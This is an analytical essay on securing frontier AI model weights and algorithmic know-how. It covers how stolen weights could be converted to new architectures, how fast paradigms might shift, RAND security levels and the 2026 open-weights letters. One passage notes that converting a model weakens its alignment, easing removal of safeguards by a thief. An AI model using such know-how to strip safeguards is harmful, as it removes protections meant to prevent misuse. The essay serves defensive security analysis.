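The evidence supports only rough estimates of displacement rates, so the ranges below are judgements. They vary with the size of the change, from a new training recipe to a new architecture to a leap beyond deep learning.

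| Change | λ per year | Chance within five years | What a thief would want afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| New training recipe | 0.5 to 1 | 92% to 99% | The same kind of file |
| New architecture | 0.05 to 0.15 | 22% to 53% | A new kind of file |
| Leap beyond deep learning | 0.01 to 0.05 | 5% to 22% | A new kind of file, or hardly any file if training is cheap |

New training recipes have come often. Chatbots arrived in late 2022, reasoning models in September 2024 and reliable agents in late 2025. The gaps of roughly 22 and 14 months correspond to rates of about 0.5 and 0.9 new recipes per year. Even at a high rate, new recipes reduce the value of older weights little, because developers have usually applied the new training to familiar kinds of models.

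The range for a new architecture counts only cases where a different design overtakes transformers and their hybrids at the work a thief cares about. Lindy's law gives about 0.1 a year. Language systems have changed this much once in the sixteen years since 2010, which suggests about 0.06. Greenblatt's estimate leaves a 35% chance that LLMs are not the key paradigm if AGI arrives before 2035. Spread over the nine and a half years from his comment, that is a little under 0.05, but the estimate applies only loosely here because it assumes AGI arrives by then. The top of the range allows for Altman's suggestion that AI will speed up the search for new architectures. K3 is a reason to stay nearer the bottom, since developers have so far been able to add good ideas to existing designs without starting again.

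Lindy's law gives a rate of 0.05 per year for a leap beyond deep learning. If Byrnes's range of 5 to 25 years means an even chance by the fifteenth year, his forecast implies about the same average rate, with very little of the risk in the first five years. Both figures belong at the top of the range of plausible rates. Byrnes himself estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance expect LLMs to lead smoothly to superintelligence. A planner who gives his view a one-in-five chance of being right should use a rate of about 0.01 per year.

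At fade rates of 1 to 3, which fit today's lags, a new architecture arriving at a rate of 0.05 to 0.15 a year would reduce the value of protecting a current model by only 2% to 13%, even if it eliminated the thief's entire advantage. If developers stopped publishing strong models and the fade rate fell to 0.2, the same arrival rate would reduce that value by 20% to 43%.

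## Whether old weights help to build a new kind of model

If free models stopped improving, a new architecture would reduce the value of protecting a current model by 20% to 43%, but only if it made the stolen weights worthless. That assumption is probably too strong. Weights from one architecture don't work unchanged in another, but a short period of further training can often convert a trained model to a different architecture. These conversions are the best evidence about the carry-over, r, the share of a thief's remaining advantage that survives displacement.

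### How to convert a trained model

A transformer has two main kinds of layers. Attention layers pass information between the words of a text, and feed-forward layers then work on each word separately. In *The Mamba in the Llama*, Wang, Paliotta and colleagues (2024) assumed that the feed-forward layers hold most of a model's knowledge. They kept those layers and replaced many of the attention layers with a kind that needs less computation.

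The new layers follow a state-space model design called Mamba. Like most of the attention layers in Kimi K3, they keep a fixed-size summary of the text.

Their calculation is closely related to ordinary attention. For each token (a word or part of a word), an attention layer uses its weights to compute three lists of numbers, called the query q, the key k and the value v. In a simplified form of attention, the output at token t adds up the values of all the tokens so far, each multiplied by how well its key matches the current query:

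y(t) = [q(t) · k(1)] v(1) + [q(t) · k(2)] v(2) + … + [q(t) · k(t)] v(t)

A running table S gives the same output without storing the earlier tokens:

S(t) = S(t−1) + v(t) k(t)ᵀ

y(t) = S(t) q(t)

Here v(t) k(t)ᵀ is the table of every number in v(t) multiplied by every number in k(t). Because the new layer uses the same queries, keys and values, it can start with the old layer's weights. Real attention also uses a step called softmax, which exaggerates the difference between good and bad matches. Wang and colleagues say that simply leaving it out gives poor results, so their new layers have a larger summary and some extra weights, and the layers need training.

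Bick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers to SSMs*, divided this training into three stages and called the method MOHAWK. First, each new layer learns to copy the old attention layer's pattern of how much each token draws on each earlier one. Next, it learns to reproduce the old layer's whole output. Every layer trains separately in these two stages. Finally, the researchers copy in the rest of the old weights and train the complete model to match the probability the old model gives to every possible next token.

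Wang and colleagues also tested how much the old attention weights contribute by training two versions with the same recipe. The new layers started from the old attention weights in one version and from random numbers in the other. The first version scored 48% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The second scored 26%, about what guessing would give with four options per question.

### The cost in training and quality

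Later projects have converted newer and larger models. *Jet-Nemotron* (Gu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), from the chipmaker Nvidia, searched for the few attention layers that a model most needed to keep. *Priming* (Chattopadhyay, Nunez and colleagues, 2026), from Amazon, converted models with up to 32 billion weights. *On-Policy Attention Linearization* (Raje, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) added a stage in which the new model writes text and the old one scores every token.

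| Conversion | Full attention layers kept | Further training | New model compared with old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bick and colleagues, Phi-1.5 | 4 of 24 | 5 billion tokens | 66.0% and 67.2% on general tests |
| Wang and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | Half | 20 billion tokens | 7.3 and 8.0 out of 10 for chat |
| Wang and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | None | 20 billion tokens | 5.6 and 8.0 out of 10 for chat |
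| Gu and colleagues, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 2 of 28 | 400 billion tokens | 49.6% and 38.4% in mathematics |
| Chattopadhyay and colleagues, Qwen3 32B | Half | Under 0.5% of the original | Within about 1% in reasoning, after equal training |
| Raje and colleagues, Qwen3 4B | 9 of 36 | 3 billion tokens | 67.6% and 81.1% in mathematics |

Training a model from scratch takes far more data than converting an existing one. Qwen3 8B was originally trained on 36 trillion tokens, and Chattopadhyay and colleagues converted it using fewer than 150 billion. Wang and colleagues built each of their hybrids in less than five days on eight data-centre chips. The hybrids performed as well as or better than Mamba models of similar size that other groups had trained from scratch on 1.2 to 3.5 trillion tokens.

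Converting an old model takes more training when the developer also wants to improve it. Ant Group, a Chinese technology company, built its Ling-2.6 models by changing the attention layers of the trillion-weight Ling-2.0 instead of training a new model from scratch. This took about 9.6 trillion tokens, though much of the training was also meant to improve the model and let it handle longer texts. SGLang's *Ling 2.5 1T* puts the training corpus of the generation before Ling-2.5 at 20 trillion tokens, so the upgrade used about half as many tokens as that generation's training.

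Converted models lose more quality when they keep less attention. In one series of conversions by Wang and colleagues, the chat score was 7.3 with half of the attention layers, 6.7 with a quarter, 6.5 with an eighth and 5.6 with none. So old weights would help less in building a new design without attention than they do in building the hybrids.

The gain in the Nvidia result doesn't show that conversion improves a model, because Gu and colleagues added high-quality mathematics and programming data during the later training that the old model wasn't trained on. Chattopadhyay and colleagues made a fairer comparison by giving the old transformer the same extra training as the hybrid. The hybrid beat the original model by 3.8 percentage points on reasoning tests but was within about 1% of the retrained transformer. The extra training therefore explains the gain, and the conversion itself barely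 reduced performance.

Average scores can also hide large losses on difficult work. Raje and colleagues tested several earlier conversions on finding facts buried in long texts. The best kept 68% of its original model's accuracy, while another found almost none of the facts, though its original model had found them all. Some of these conversions had scored well on short multiple-choice questions. Their new method kept all of this ability to find facts, but its results in mathematics were uneven. After conversion, Qwen3 4B fell from 96.4% to 92.0% on a standard set of problems, and from 63.7% to 40.4% on the 2025 AIME, a hard American school contest.

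The results on hard problems matter most for theft, because closed models are furthest ahead of free ones on difficult work. If a stolen model lost only its ability to solve hard problems when converted, the thief would still lose much of the reason for stealing it. More training may reduce this loss, since scores on the contest were still rising when Raje and colleagues stopped training.

Conversion can also weaken what a developer taught a model in its final training. *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026) warns that its converted models may follow instructions less well and lose some of their alignment, the training that makes a model behave as its developer intends. It says all existing methods for converting models into hybrids share this shortcoming. A thief would have to retrain the model to follow instructions as well as before, but would have less work to do to remove its safeguards.

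### From word-by-word models to diffusion

Most language models write one token at a time. A diffusion language model starts with blanks and fills in many at once over several rounds, which can be faster. It can use nearly the same network as a token-by-token model, so a developer can start with almost all the old weights and train the model to fill in blanks instead of predicting the next token.

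*Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models* (2025), a survey, describes an early example, DiffuLLaMA. Its developers converted Meta's LLaMA 2 7B into a diffusion model using under 200 billion tokens, whereas training from scratch would have taken trillions. DiffuLLaMA performed almost as well as the original model, though slightly worse on some tests. *Dream 7B* (2025) used 580 billion tokens for a similar conversion. It also notes that the same method can quickly turn each better word-by-word model into a better diffusion model. The method would work equally well on a stolen model.

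*LLaDA2.0* (2025) describes the conversion of two much larger Ant Group models, with 16 billion and 100 billion weights, into diffusion models. Bie, Cao and colleagues found that switching directly from word-by-word prediction to diffusion tends to make training unstable and destroy much of what the model knows, so they made the change gradually. A word-by-word model can be seen as a diffusion model that fills in blocks of one token. They raised the block size in steps from 1 to 4,096 tokens, trained the model on a large amount of text at that size, and then reduced the block size again so that the model would run efficiently.

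Across 47 benchmarks, the smaller diffusion model averaged 64.3, compared with 65.8 for its word-by-word counterpart. The larger one averaged 73.2, compared with 72.2 for its counterpart. As with the hybrids, the smaller model lost more on hard problems. It scored 36.7% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 47.7% for its counterpart, and 64.2% on a test of logic puzzles, compared with 79.9%.

Bie and colleagues say that diffusion models trained from scratch had mostly stayed at 8 billion weights or fewer and still lagged behind the best word-by-word models. They blame this on less training data and less mature software. Converting existing word-by-word models let them use what other developers had already invested, and reach a size at which few would have risked training a diffusion model from scratch.

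More recent work departs a little further from the original design. *Large Language Continuous Diffusion Models* (2026) trained models to remove noise from lists of numbers that stand for words, instead of filling in blanks. It compared training a 3-billion-weight model from scratch with starting from a word-by-word model. The best version started from the old weights and used an extra training term that tied it to word-by-word prediction.

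### Old models as makers of training data

Converting an old model to a new design requires the layers of the two designs to roughly correspond. An old model can also help a new one that shares none of its layers, by producing or improving the new model's training data. It can write examples, grade the new model's attempts, or pick out the most useful parts of a large dataset.

Some of the conversions already use old models this way. Wang and colleagues had the old model write answers to a set of prompts and trained the new one on those answers. In later experiments they used a model with 70 billion weights to teach models with 3 billion and 8 billion, so the teacher's layers didn't have to match the student's.

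Raje and colleagues found that an old model helped train another model more by grading its text than by writing text for it. They gave three copies of the same partly trained model an equal amount of further training. The copy that learned from the old model's judgments of the copy's own text scored 33.3% on the 2024 AIME, while the copies that learned from the old model's text or from ordinary text each scored about 17%. A model trained only on good text doesn't learn how to recover after making a mistake, but a grader can show it what to do next.

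The new model also inherited old weights in all these experiments, so they don't show what the data would achieve alone. The closest evidence is the version that Wang and colleagues started without the old attention weights. It was trained on the same data but did no better than guessing on the multiple-choice exam, though it would presumably have improved with much more training. Data from an old model can therefore save a developer the trouble of collecting and sorting material, but the new model still needs most of its own training, which takes many chips.

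Distillation can supply such data without stealing the weights, unless the developer keeps the model private or the model refuses to answer. Someone who has the weights can also see the probability of every possible next token, which the best conversion methods use and a public service usually doesn't show in full.

Data and grading from an old model should be most useful to a new system that learns mainly from text or program code. An old model can produce both in large amounts, and it can write tests that check whether a program works. The help runs out as the new system improves. Raje and colleagues chose the original model as the teacher because they wanted to recover lost abilities, not to add new ones. A new kind of system would have to outperform the old kind to displace it, and learning to match the old model's predictions won't make it better than the old model.

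The old model would be much less useful to a system that learned from video, like the world models that Yann LeCun favours. When such a system predicts what happens next in a video of a falling cup, the rest of the video shows whether it was right. A language model could label clips or throw out useless ones, but a free model could probably do this nearly as well, so a stolen one would add little.

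Systems that learn from their own experience might need even less help from an old model. When AlphaZero taught itself Go, the rules determined who had won. Most real tasks, such as office work, have no such rules, so an old model might be useful for inventing practice tasks and judging the results. If the new system learned more like people do, as Steven Byrnes expects, it could start with almost nothing from the old model.

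### Close relatives only

Every conversion described here is between similar kinds of deep learning model. The old and new models are both large networks that process tokens, and most of the new ones keep the feed-forward layers and some attention. *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* says that its method is only for transformers and that other starting designs would need more research. *Don't Retrain, Align* (2026) cites earlier work suggesting that the difference between word-by-word and diffusion models is partly in how they generate text, and that they are therefore less clearly separate families.

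Researchers also choose new designs that suit conversion. Bick and colleagues altered the Mamba design so that its parts would correspond more directly to those of the old model. Old weights could be harder to convert to a design developed for other reasons. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the designs they found by starting from a trained transformer might not be the best for training from scratch.

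The evidence that old weights help is therefore strongest for changes like the new attention layers in Kimi K3, which matter least here because the fade rate already includes them. Displacement would require a system that beat transformers and their hybrids, and nobody has yet shown that old weights would help to build one.

### Estimates of the carry-over

Anyone can convert a free model by these methods, and Amazon has published its code. Converting a stolen model therefore gives a thief only its remaining lead over the best free model, converted the same way. Suppose the stolen model scores 80 on a test and the free model scores 60. If each keeps 90% of its score after conversion, the gap shrinks from 20 points to 18, so r is 0.9.

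By the same reasoning, some uses of old weights add nothing to r. Gu and colleagues recommend conversion as a way to test new designs with little compute, because a design that does badly after conversion is unlikely to succeed in full training. A freely available model would work as well as a stolen one for these tests.

On the AIME contests, the two models that Raje and colleagues converted kept 63% to 89% of their old scores. The conversion by Chattopadhyay and colleagues, which used far more training, lost about 1% on average across their reasoning tests. If a free model lost about the same share, r for a change of this size would be roughly 0.7 to 1. No experiment covers the other ranges in the table, so they are guesses based on how the new system might learn.

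| Change | What the old weights could supply | r |
|---|---|---|
| New attention layers, or a switch to diffusion | Most of the new model's starting weights | 0.7 to 1 |
| A very different network within deep learning | Training data and grading | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| A break with deep learning | A few labels, tests or practice tasks | 0 to 0.1 |

For a very different network, the top of the range applies if the system learns from text and code, and the bottom applies if it learns from video. All the estimates cover only the use of the old weights in building the new model, and leave out the research that the old model could do for its holder. They also apply only to relative uses.

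The uncertainty about r affects the value of protection mainly if stolen models stay useful for years. The following figures assume that a very different network arrives at a rate of 0.1 a year. With slow fading (δ = 0.2), displacement would remove 33% of the value if nothing carried over (r = 0), 30% if r is 0.1 and 17% if r is 0.5. With fast fading (δ = 2), which is closer to today's rate, the losses would be 4.8%, 4.3% and 2.4%.

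## How much know-how carries over, and whether to guard it instead

A thief could steal the know-how behind a model as well as the model itself. Old weights may be of little use in a very different kind of network, but a method for filtering data or keeping thousands of chips working together might still help. That is a reason, though perhaps not a sufficient one, for a developer who expects a new paradigm to guard its ideas rather than its weights.

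### What an insight is worth to a thief

RAND extended its work on weights to this kind of know-how in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). The paper defines algorithmic insights as new techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve AI systems, for instance by making them more efficient or more capable. An insight may concern how to train a model (such as a new architecture or a better way to filter data), how to refine a trained model, or how to run one cheaply. The definition excludes weights, raw datasets and general knowledge that is already public.

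How valuable an insight remains after a change of paradigm depends largely on its transferability and shelf life. Transferability is how easily the insight works with other kinds of models, chips and tasks. Shelf life is how long it gives an advantage, which can range from weeks to years depending on how soon a better technique replaces it or somebody else discovers it.

Stolen weights give a thief a working model at once, while a stolen insight can improve every model the thief builds from then on. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce the kinds of answers people prefer. Somebody who had stolen the technique before its developers published it would not have had a model to run, but they could have made any language model they trained much more useful.

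That benefit depends on what else the thief has. A stolen training recipe is little use to somebody without enough chips, data and skilled engineers. A criminal gang can run stolen weights on rented chips, but it would have to sell a stolen recipe to gain from it. Even a developer known for efficient methods needs a lot of hardware. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of its V3 model, but analysts put its total hardware spending at well over $500 million.

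### Where past gains came from

We can judge how much know-how would carry over by asking which kind has mattered most so far. Researchers often measure the effect of know-how by how much less computing a newer method needs to reach the same performance. By that measure, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that language models became about 22,000 times as efficient to train between 2012 and 2023.

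In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to trace that gain to particular inventions. They took a small modern transformer, removed one improvement at a time and measured how much extra computing it then needed. Most of the improvements saved less than half the computing. Together, the changes they tested, including the switch from the older LSTM networks to transformers, made training only 7.9 times as efficient, whereas multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7.

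The missing gains seem to depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with computing. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They extended the trend to the training budgets of 2023 and estimated that switching from LSTMs to early transformers made training 352 times as efficient. The later transformer improvements that they tested helped by about the same factor at every size.

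They estimate that all the inventions together produced a 3,360-fold gain. Because the gains multiply, they calculated each invention's share on a logarithmic scale, so two successive tenfold gains each count as half of a hundredfold gain. The switch to transformers accounts for 72%. Another 16% comes from Chinchilla scaling, a rule for better balancing a model's size with the amount of data it trains on. Everything else accounts for the remaining 12%.

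The 72% is uncertain. Ho and colleagues had fitted a statistical model to results from 230 earlier language models and credited the transformer with a sevenfold gain, or about 20% of the total. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which comments on an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' study, mainly objects that the trend comes from tiny training runs. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated it across about five orders of magnitude, and nobody knows whether it holds that far. They also acknowledge that better tuning might have improved their LSTMs.

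If these studies are even roughly right, a new architecture could make much of the old efficiency know-how obsolete. But the transformer and Chinchilla scaling have been public for years, so they give no advantage to someone who steals a developer's secrets today. Theft matters for the know-how that developers still keep secret, which none of these studies could measure.

Scale also affects who would benefit from a theft. The same idea might reduce the compute a small laboratory needs by a factor of eight, and the compute a company with a huge data centre needs by a factor of several hundred. A state with few chips would therefore gain less from stealing an architecture than its owner would gain from using it. An idea that looks modest in small experiments may also prove important at large scale, so a developer may not know which of its ideas to guard.

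### Better data

Gundlach and colleagues did not test improvements in data, which may account for a large part of recent progress. Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) compares Llama 2, which learned mostly from ordinary web pages, with Qwen3, whose developers gave it vast amounts of artificial mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Epoch AI largely accepts the argument and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including practice tasks for reinforcement learning.

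Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by training small models with different combinations of old and new recipes and data. They used one published training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. At their largest budget, six years of better data made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for six years of better recipes.

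They also found that better data helped roughly as much with an old recipe as with a new one. Adding a fixed bonus for the data and another for the recipe explained 88% of the variation in scores. This is the best available sign that data work carries over from one design to another. But the gains overlapped. Patel and Han's yearly figure for both kinds of improvement together implies a gain of about 15 times over the six years, less than the 44 times given by multiplying the separate gains of 12 and 3.7.

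All the recipes were for transformers, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about a very different network. Patel and Han also suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from lower-quality text.

### What would survive a new architecture

The switch to transformers in 2017 gives some idea of what know-how might survive the next switch. Several of the important techniques that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give as examples are older than the transformer. Gradient clipping, which stops a single bad example from wrecking a training run, comes from a 2013 paper on recurrent networks, the family that includes LSTMs. Adam, a method for adjusting weights, dates from 2014, and distillation from 2015. Developers still use all three. A list of important techniques favours those that lasted, but these examples show that know-how can remain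 useful after developers move on from the design its inventors had in mind.

Other know-how lost its value. LSTM specialists had worked out how much "dropout" to use. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training so that it doesn't memorise its examples. When Gundlach and colleagues turned dropout off, their LSTMs improved, because huge web datasets rarely repeat text often enough for a model to memorise it. The change in data made the old skill obsolete even though the network was still an LSTM.

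The table sorts today's know-how by how much of it would probably help with a new kind of system. The entries are judgements.

| Know-how | A very different network within deep learning | A break with deep learning |
|---|---|---|
| Running large clusters of chips | Most of it | Some, if training still needs many chips |
| Collecting, filtering and generating data | Most, if the system learns from text and code | Little |
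| Testing what a system can do | Nearly all | Most |
| Building practice tasks for reinforcement learning | Most | Some |
| Predicting how a design will improve with scale | The method, but not the numbers | Little |
| Tuning and code for one design | Little | None |

Tests and practice tasks should stay useful longest because they describe the work rather than the system that does it. For example, a task to write a working program, graded by running the program, would suit any system that can write code. Experience with large clusters should also stay useful, since engineers have to find failed chips among tens of thousands whatever network they are training.

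Much other know-how applies to only one design. FlashAttention, for example, organises the transformer's attention calculation so that the chip spends less time moving numbers in and out of memory. It wouldn't help a network without attention. A new design would also need its own tuning. Gundlach and colleagues note that researchers took years to learn how best to scale up transformers, and that another architecture might take similar effort.

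A carry-over (r) of about 0.5 therefore seems reasonable for a developer's secret know-how if the next paradigm is a very different network within deep learning. That is at the top of the range for old weights. It is a guess, since outsiders don't know what the secrets are.

### Lessons from cement kilns and chip-making machines

Research on older industries helps explain why know-how survives some changes and not others. Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson (1986) studied cement makers, airlines and minicomputer manufacturers, and distinguished changes that destroy a company's competence from those that enhance it. In the 1890s, rotary kilns made most of the skill of running vertical cement kilns useless. Thomas Edison's longer rotary kiln of 1909 was also a great advance, but cement makers could apply what they already knew to it. Newcomers tended to introduce the changes that destroyed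 competence, while established companies introduced most of those that enhanced it.

A new architecture within deep learning would probably preserve much of developers' know-how, as the longer kiln did, because they could keep their chips, most of their data methods and their tests. A brain-like system of the kind Steven Byrnes expects would preserve less, more like the first rotary kiln. Unlike a vertical kiln, which could not help anyone design a rotary one, today's models can do some of the research that leads to their replacements. This favours anyone who already has good models, including someone who stole them.

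Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark (1990) described a less obvious way for know-how to fail. In what they called architectural innovation, the parts of a product stay much the same but fit together differently. Their main case was machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon. Kasper Instruments led the market for machines that pressed the pattern against the silicon. Canon then sold one that held the two slightly apart. Kasper's engineers examined it and decided it was a copy of their own. They missed how much the small gap changed the way the parts had to work together, and Kasper lost its lead.

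The transformer was partly an innovation of this kind, because attention already existed as an addition to recurrent networks. Someone who stole a leading laboratory's notes in 2016 would have found many of the right parts, along with much advice on improving recurrent networks. Stolen know-how can therefore mislead a thief after a change of architecture. But AI researchers can correct such mistakes faster than Kasper did, because they can read about a rival design and try a small version within days. The risk of being misled is greatest for designs whose advantage appears only at large scale.

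### What a written secret leaves out

Stolen documents may also be harder to use than they look. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that building a nuclear weapon depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and cannot fully write down. Their evidence includes the Soviet copy of the American plutonium bomb. In June 1945, shortly before the United States tested the bomb, the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of it. MacKenzie and Spinardi recount in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that the copy still took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original. Britain's copy also took longer than the original, even though British scientists had worked on the American bomb.

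The Americans had also underestimated the practical work. According to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, the first plans for the Los Alamos laboratory provided for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later it had a technical staff of about 3,000. Much of their work concerned problems that had looked minor on paper, such as moulding explosives without cracks or bubbles.

Nuclear weapons designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that they could not calculate an explosion from basic physics and needed full tests to correct their computer programs. AI developers similarly cannot calculate from theory how a large model will turn out, and small trial runs can mislead them. A thief who reads that a method works still has to find settings that suit its own chips and data.

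But the comparison probably overstates how well tacit knowledge protects AI secrets. The Soviet Union took four years largely because it had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war. The nearest equivalent to plutonium in AI is chips, which a large state or company may already have. Training code is also a more complete set of instructions than a sketch of a bomb, because a computer can run it. Many likely thieves already employ experienced AI researchers, who may need only a hint, and AI agents can now supply some of the missing engineering skill.

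A rival can also hire the people who have the tacit knowledge. Limits on outgoing data don't stop an engineer from taking a new job, and the engineer may be more useful to the rival than the documents.

### Secrets first or weights first

In the *Lock Down the Labs* section of *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued for protecting secrets before weights. He thought that stealing GPT-4's weights would do little for China, and that weights would need the highest security only as AGI came close. But laboratories, he said, were already inventing the "next paradigm", a mixture of reinforcement learning, self-play and artificial data, so these secrets needed top security years before the weights did. He estimated that stealing them would be worth at least as much to China as having a data centre ten times as large.

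He also thought developers could keep these secrets. Many people might know the basic idea of a breakthrough, he wrote, but probably only dozens at each laboratory needed the important details, and a company could vet and watch those people closely. He pointed to trading firms that keep their edge even though an employee could give it away in an hour's conversation.

Aschenbrenner was right about the direction of research. OpenAI's o1, released a few months later, relied heavily on reinforcement learning. But DeepSeek caught up within months and published its method, and nobody has shown that it needed stolen secrets to do so. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give reasoning models as an example of an insight that outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer. Tighter security at OpenAI could have delayed a thief before the release, but it couldn't have hidden that the approach worked once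 customers were using it.

Aschenbrenner's example supports guarding secrets during the months before a release. It gives little reason to neglect weights, because the new paradigm was only a new training recipe.

Miles Brundage, who used to advise OpenAI on policy, took nearly the opposite view in 2025. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, he argues that developers can realistically protect weights, for much the same reasons RAND gave in 2024. However, he suspects that the drawbacks of protecting a large share of algorithmic secrets would be too great, because most of them fit into a sentence or two. Dividing information among separate teams also means that fewer people can spot a mistake or solve a problem. He accepts that some secrets are worth guarding for a while.

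Brundage adds that secrets are valuable only because they help somebody make or use better weights on computing hardware. This is true, but it is more reassuring about a thief without chips than about a state that can use the secrets to train a model in its own data centres.

### Putting numbers on the two kinds of theft

In *Security Forecast*, part of the AI 2027 scenario, Dean (2025) tried to compare how hard it is to steal weights and to steal secrets. He defined good protection of weights as a 95% chance of stopping a given class of attacker from stealing a frontier model within two months. For secrets, the attacker must not get more than 1 kilobyte, or about 170 words, of the most important 10 kilobytes the company produced in the past month. The weights in his comparison take up 2 terabytes. Dean describes the difference in size as about a millionfold, but by his own figures it is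 two billionfold.

He expected that in 2026 about 2,000 people at the leading American company would have access to more than a tenth of its most important recent secrets. He assumed that up to 1% of them, or 20 people, would be leaking those secrets to a rival state, having started from a figure of 0.5% based roughly on the Manhattan Project. He thought that even a company that cut access to 200 people would probably still have a spy.

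His assumptions can also be used to test Aschenbrenner's proposal. If each person has an independent 1% chance of being a spy, the chance of at least one spy is 87% among 200 people and 26% among 30. Restricting a secret to a few dozen people would therefore greatly reduce the risk from spies, provided so few people can do the work. It would not stop rivals from hiring those people or making the same discovery, and a larger group might still know the basic idea.

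Dean's numbers are guesses for a fictional scenario, though he polled security professionals to inform some of them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts and did not try to estimate the chance of theft. They identified 44 methods of attack, six of them specific to insights, such as drawing secrets out of an employee in conversation or reading a screen over somebody's shoulder. The experts thought even amateurs could use several of the 44, including exploiting exposed passwords and careless former employees.

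RAND's five security levels for protecting insights rely mainly on compartmentalizing information. In one example, a data specialist wants to know how a training recipe behaves with different mixtures of text. At Level 3, she gets a summary and never sees the recipe. At Level 5, she doesn't know who works on the recipe, and she gets the summary on a removable drive that two people must handle together. Level 5 also includes travel restrictions and on-site living quarters. Compartmentalization means a spy on her team would learn very little, but it also withholds information from honest researchers who might have improved the recipe.

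### Whether displacement favours guarding ideas

The argument for guarding ideas instead of weights assumes that the ideas will still be useful after a new paradigm replaces the current one, and that developers can keep them secret. About half of the value of today's know-how might survive a switch to a very different network. But know-how also tends to stay useful for longer than a model does, which gives a new paradigm more time to arrive and make it obsolete.

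The formula for the value of protection combines these effects. Suppose the advantage from a stolen model fades at a rate of 2 a year and the advantage from a stolen insight at 0.5. Without displacement, their effective lives would be six months and two years. Suppose also that a very different network arrives at a rate of 0.1 a year. Displacement then reduces the value of guarding the weights by 4.8% if nothing carries over from them, and the value of guarding the insight by 8.3% even if half of its advantage carries over.

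Suppose the thief's initial advantage per year is the same in both cases, and a given sum would cut the chance of losing the weights by ten percentage points. Without displacement, spending that sum on guarding the insight does more good if it cuts the chance of losing the insight by more than 2.5 points. With displacement, the threshold rises to 2.6 points, and at a displacement rate of 0.5 it is 2.7. The insight may well be the better thing to guard in this example, but that is because it lasts four times as long as the weights, and the paradigm forecast barely affects the comparison.

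The forecast would matter more if free models stopped improving. If the stolen model's advantage faded at only 0.2 a year, guarding the insight would be the better use of the money only if it cut the chance of theft by more than 25 percentage points, but a displacement rate of 0.5 would lower that threshold to 9.5 points. Someone who expects weights to keep their value for years and a new paradigm to arrive soon therefore has a sound reason to move money from weights to ideas, as long as the money can make the ideas safer.

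A company has little hope of keeping secret a one-sentence trick that hundreds of its engineers use every day. It has a better chance with a complicated training system that takes tens of thousands of lines of code, or with an unreleased method that only a small team knows. Some of the know-how most likely to remain useful under a new architecture, such as large collections of practice tasks and software for running clusters, is also bulky, which makes it harder to steal whole.

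The case for guarding an idea is strongest for the central discovery behind a new paradigm, if one laboratory makes it first. That discovery could be worth more than any current model, especially if training the new system took as few chips as Byrnes expects. But its discoverers might not recognise its importance until they had tested it at scale, and by then many people might know about it. It would also lose much of its secrecy once a product showed that the approach worked.

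Developers can't guard ideas well while leaving weights exposed, because the weights can reveal some of the techniques behind a model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore start with protecting the weights, then add measures for insights. At the lower levels, much of the spending protects both, since passwords, encryption and staff checks work for a training recipe as well as a weights file. Companies have to divide money between the two mainly at Levels 4 and 5, and they can choose a different level for each. RAND gives the example of a company that protects its weights at Level 4 and its insights at Level 2 because it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights. A laboratory with a promising new architecture and no frontier model might reasonably spend more on protecting its ideas.

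## Precaution while the forecast is unsettled

A laboratory that keeps a model's weights secret can still publish them later, but once they have been published or stolen and leaked, it can't make them secret again. This favours caution while nobody knows how long today's kind of model will lead, and the laboratory can change how it divides its security budget later. How much caution is justified depends on how burdensome the precautions are and how soon that question will be settled.

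### The July 2026 letters

In the summer of 2026, people on both sides of the argument over open models accepted the asymmetry but drew opposite conclusions from it. Some US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, and technology companies responded with an open letter dated 24 July. NVIDIA's copy of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) has 25 signatures, including Meta's and Microsoft's. Microsoft's later copy adds OpenAI, Google and Amazon. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 companies.

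The signers concede that released weights "are beyond the original developer's control" and that modified copies are hard to trace, but they still oppose restrictions. They argue that attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models, and that open weights let many outside researchers look for flaws. They add that closed models aren't safe by default, because attackers can breach them too.

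Three days later Anthropic, which had not signed, published a statement by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He wrote that "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn", but he denied ever wanting a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wants mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He also thinks wide access is at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders. His example is biology, where a model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defences would take years even in the best case.

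Both sides have money at stake. NVIDIA sells the chips that people need to run open models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

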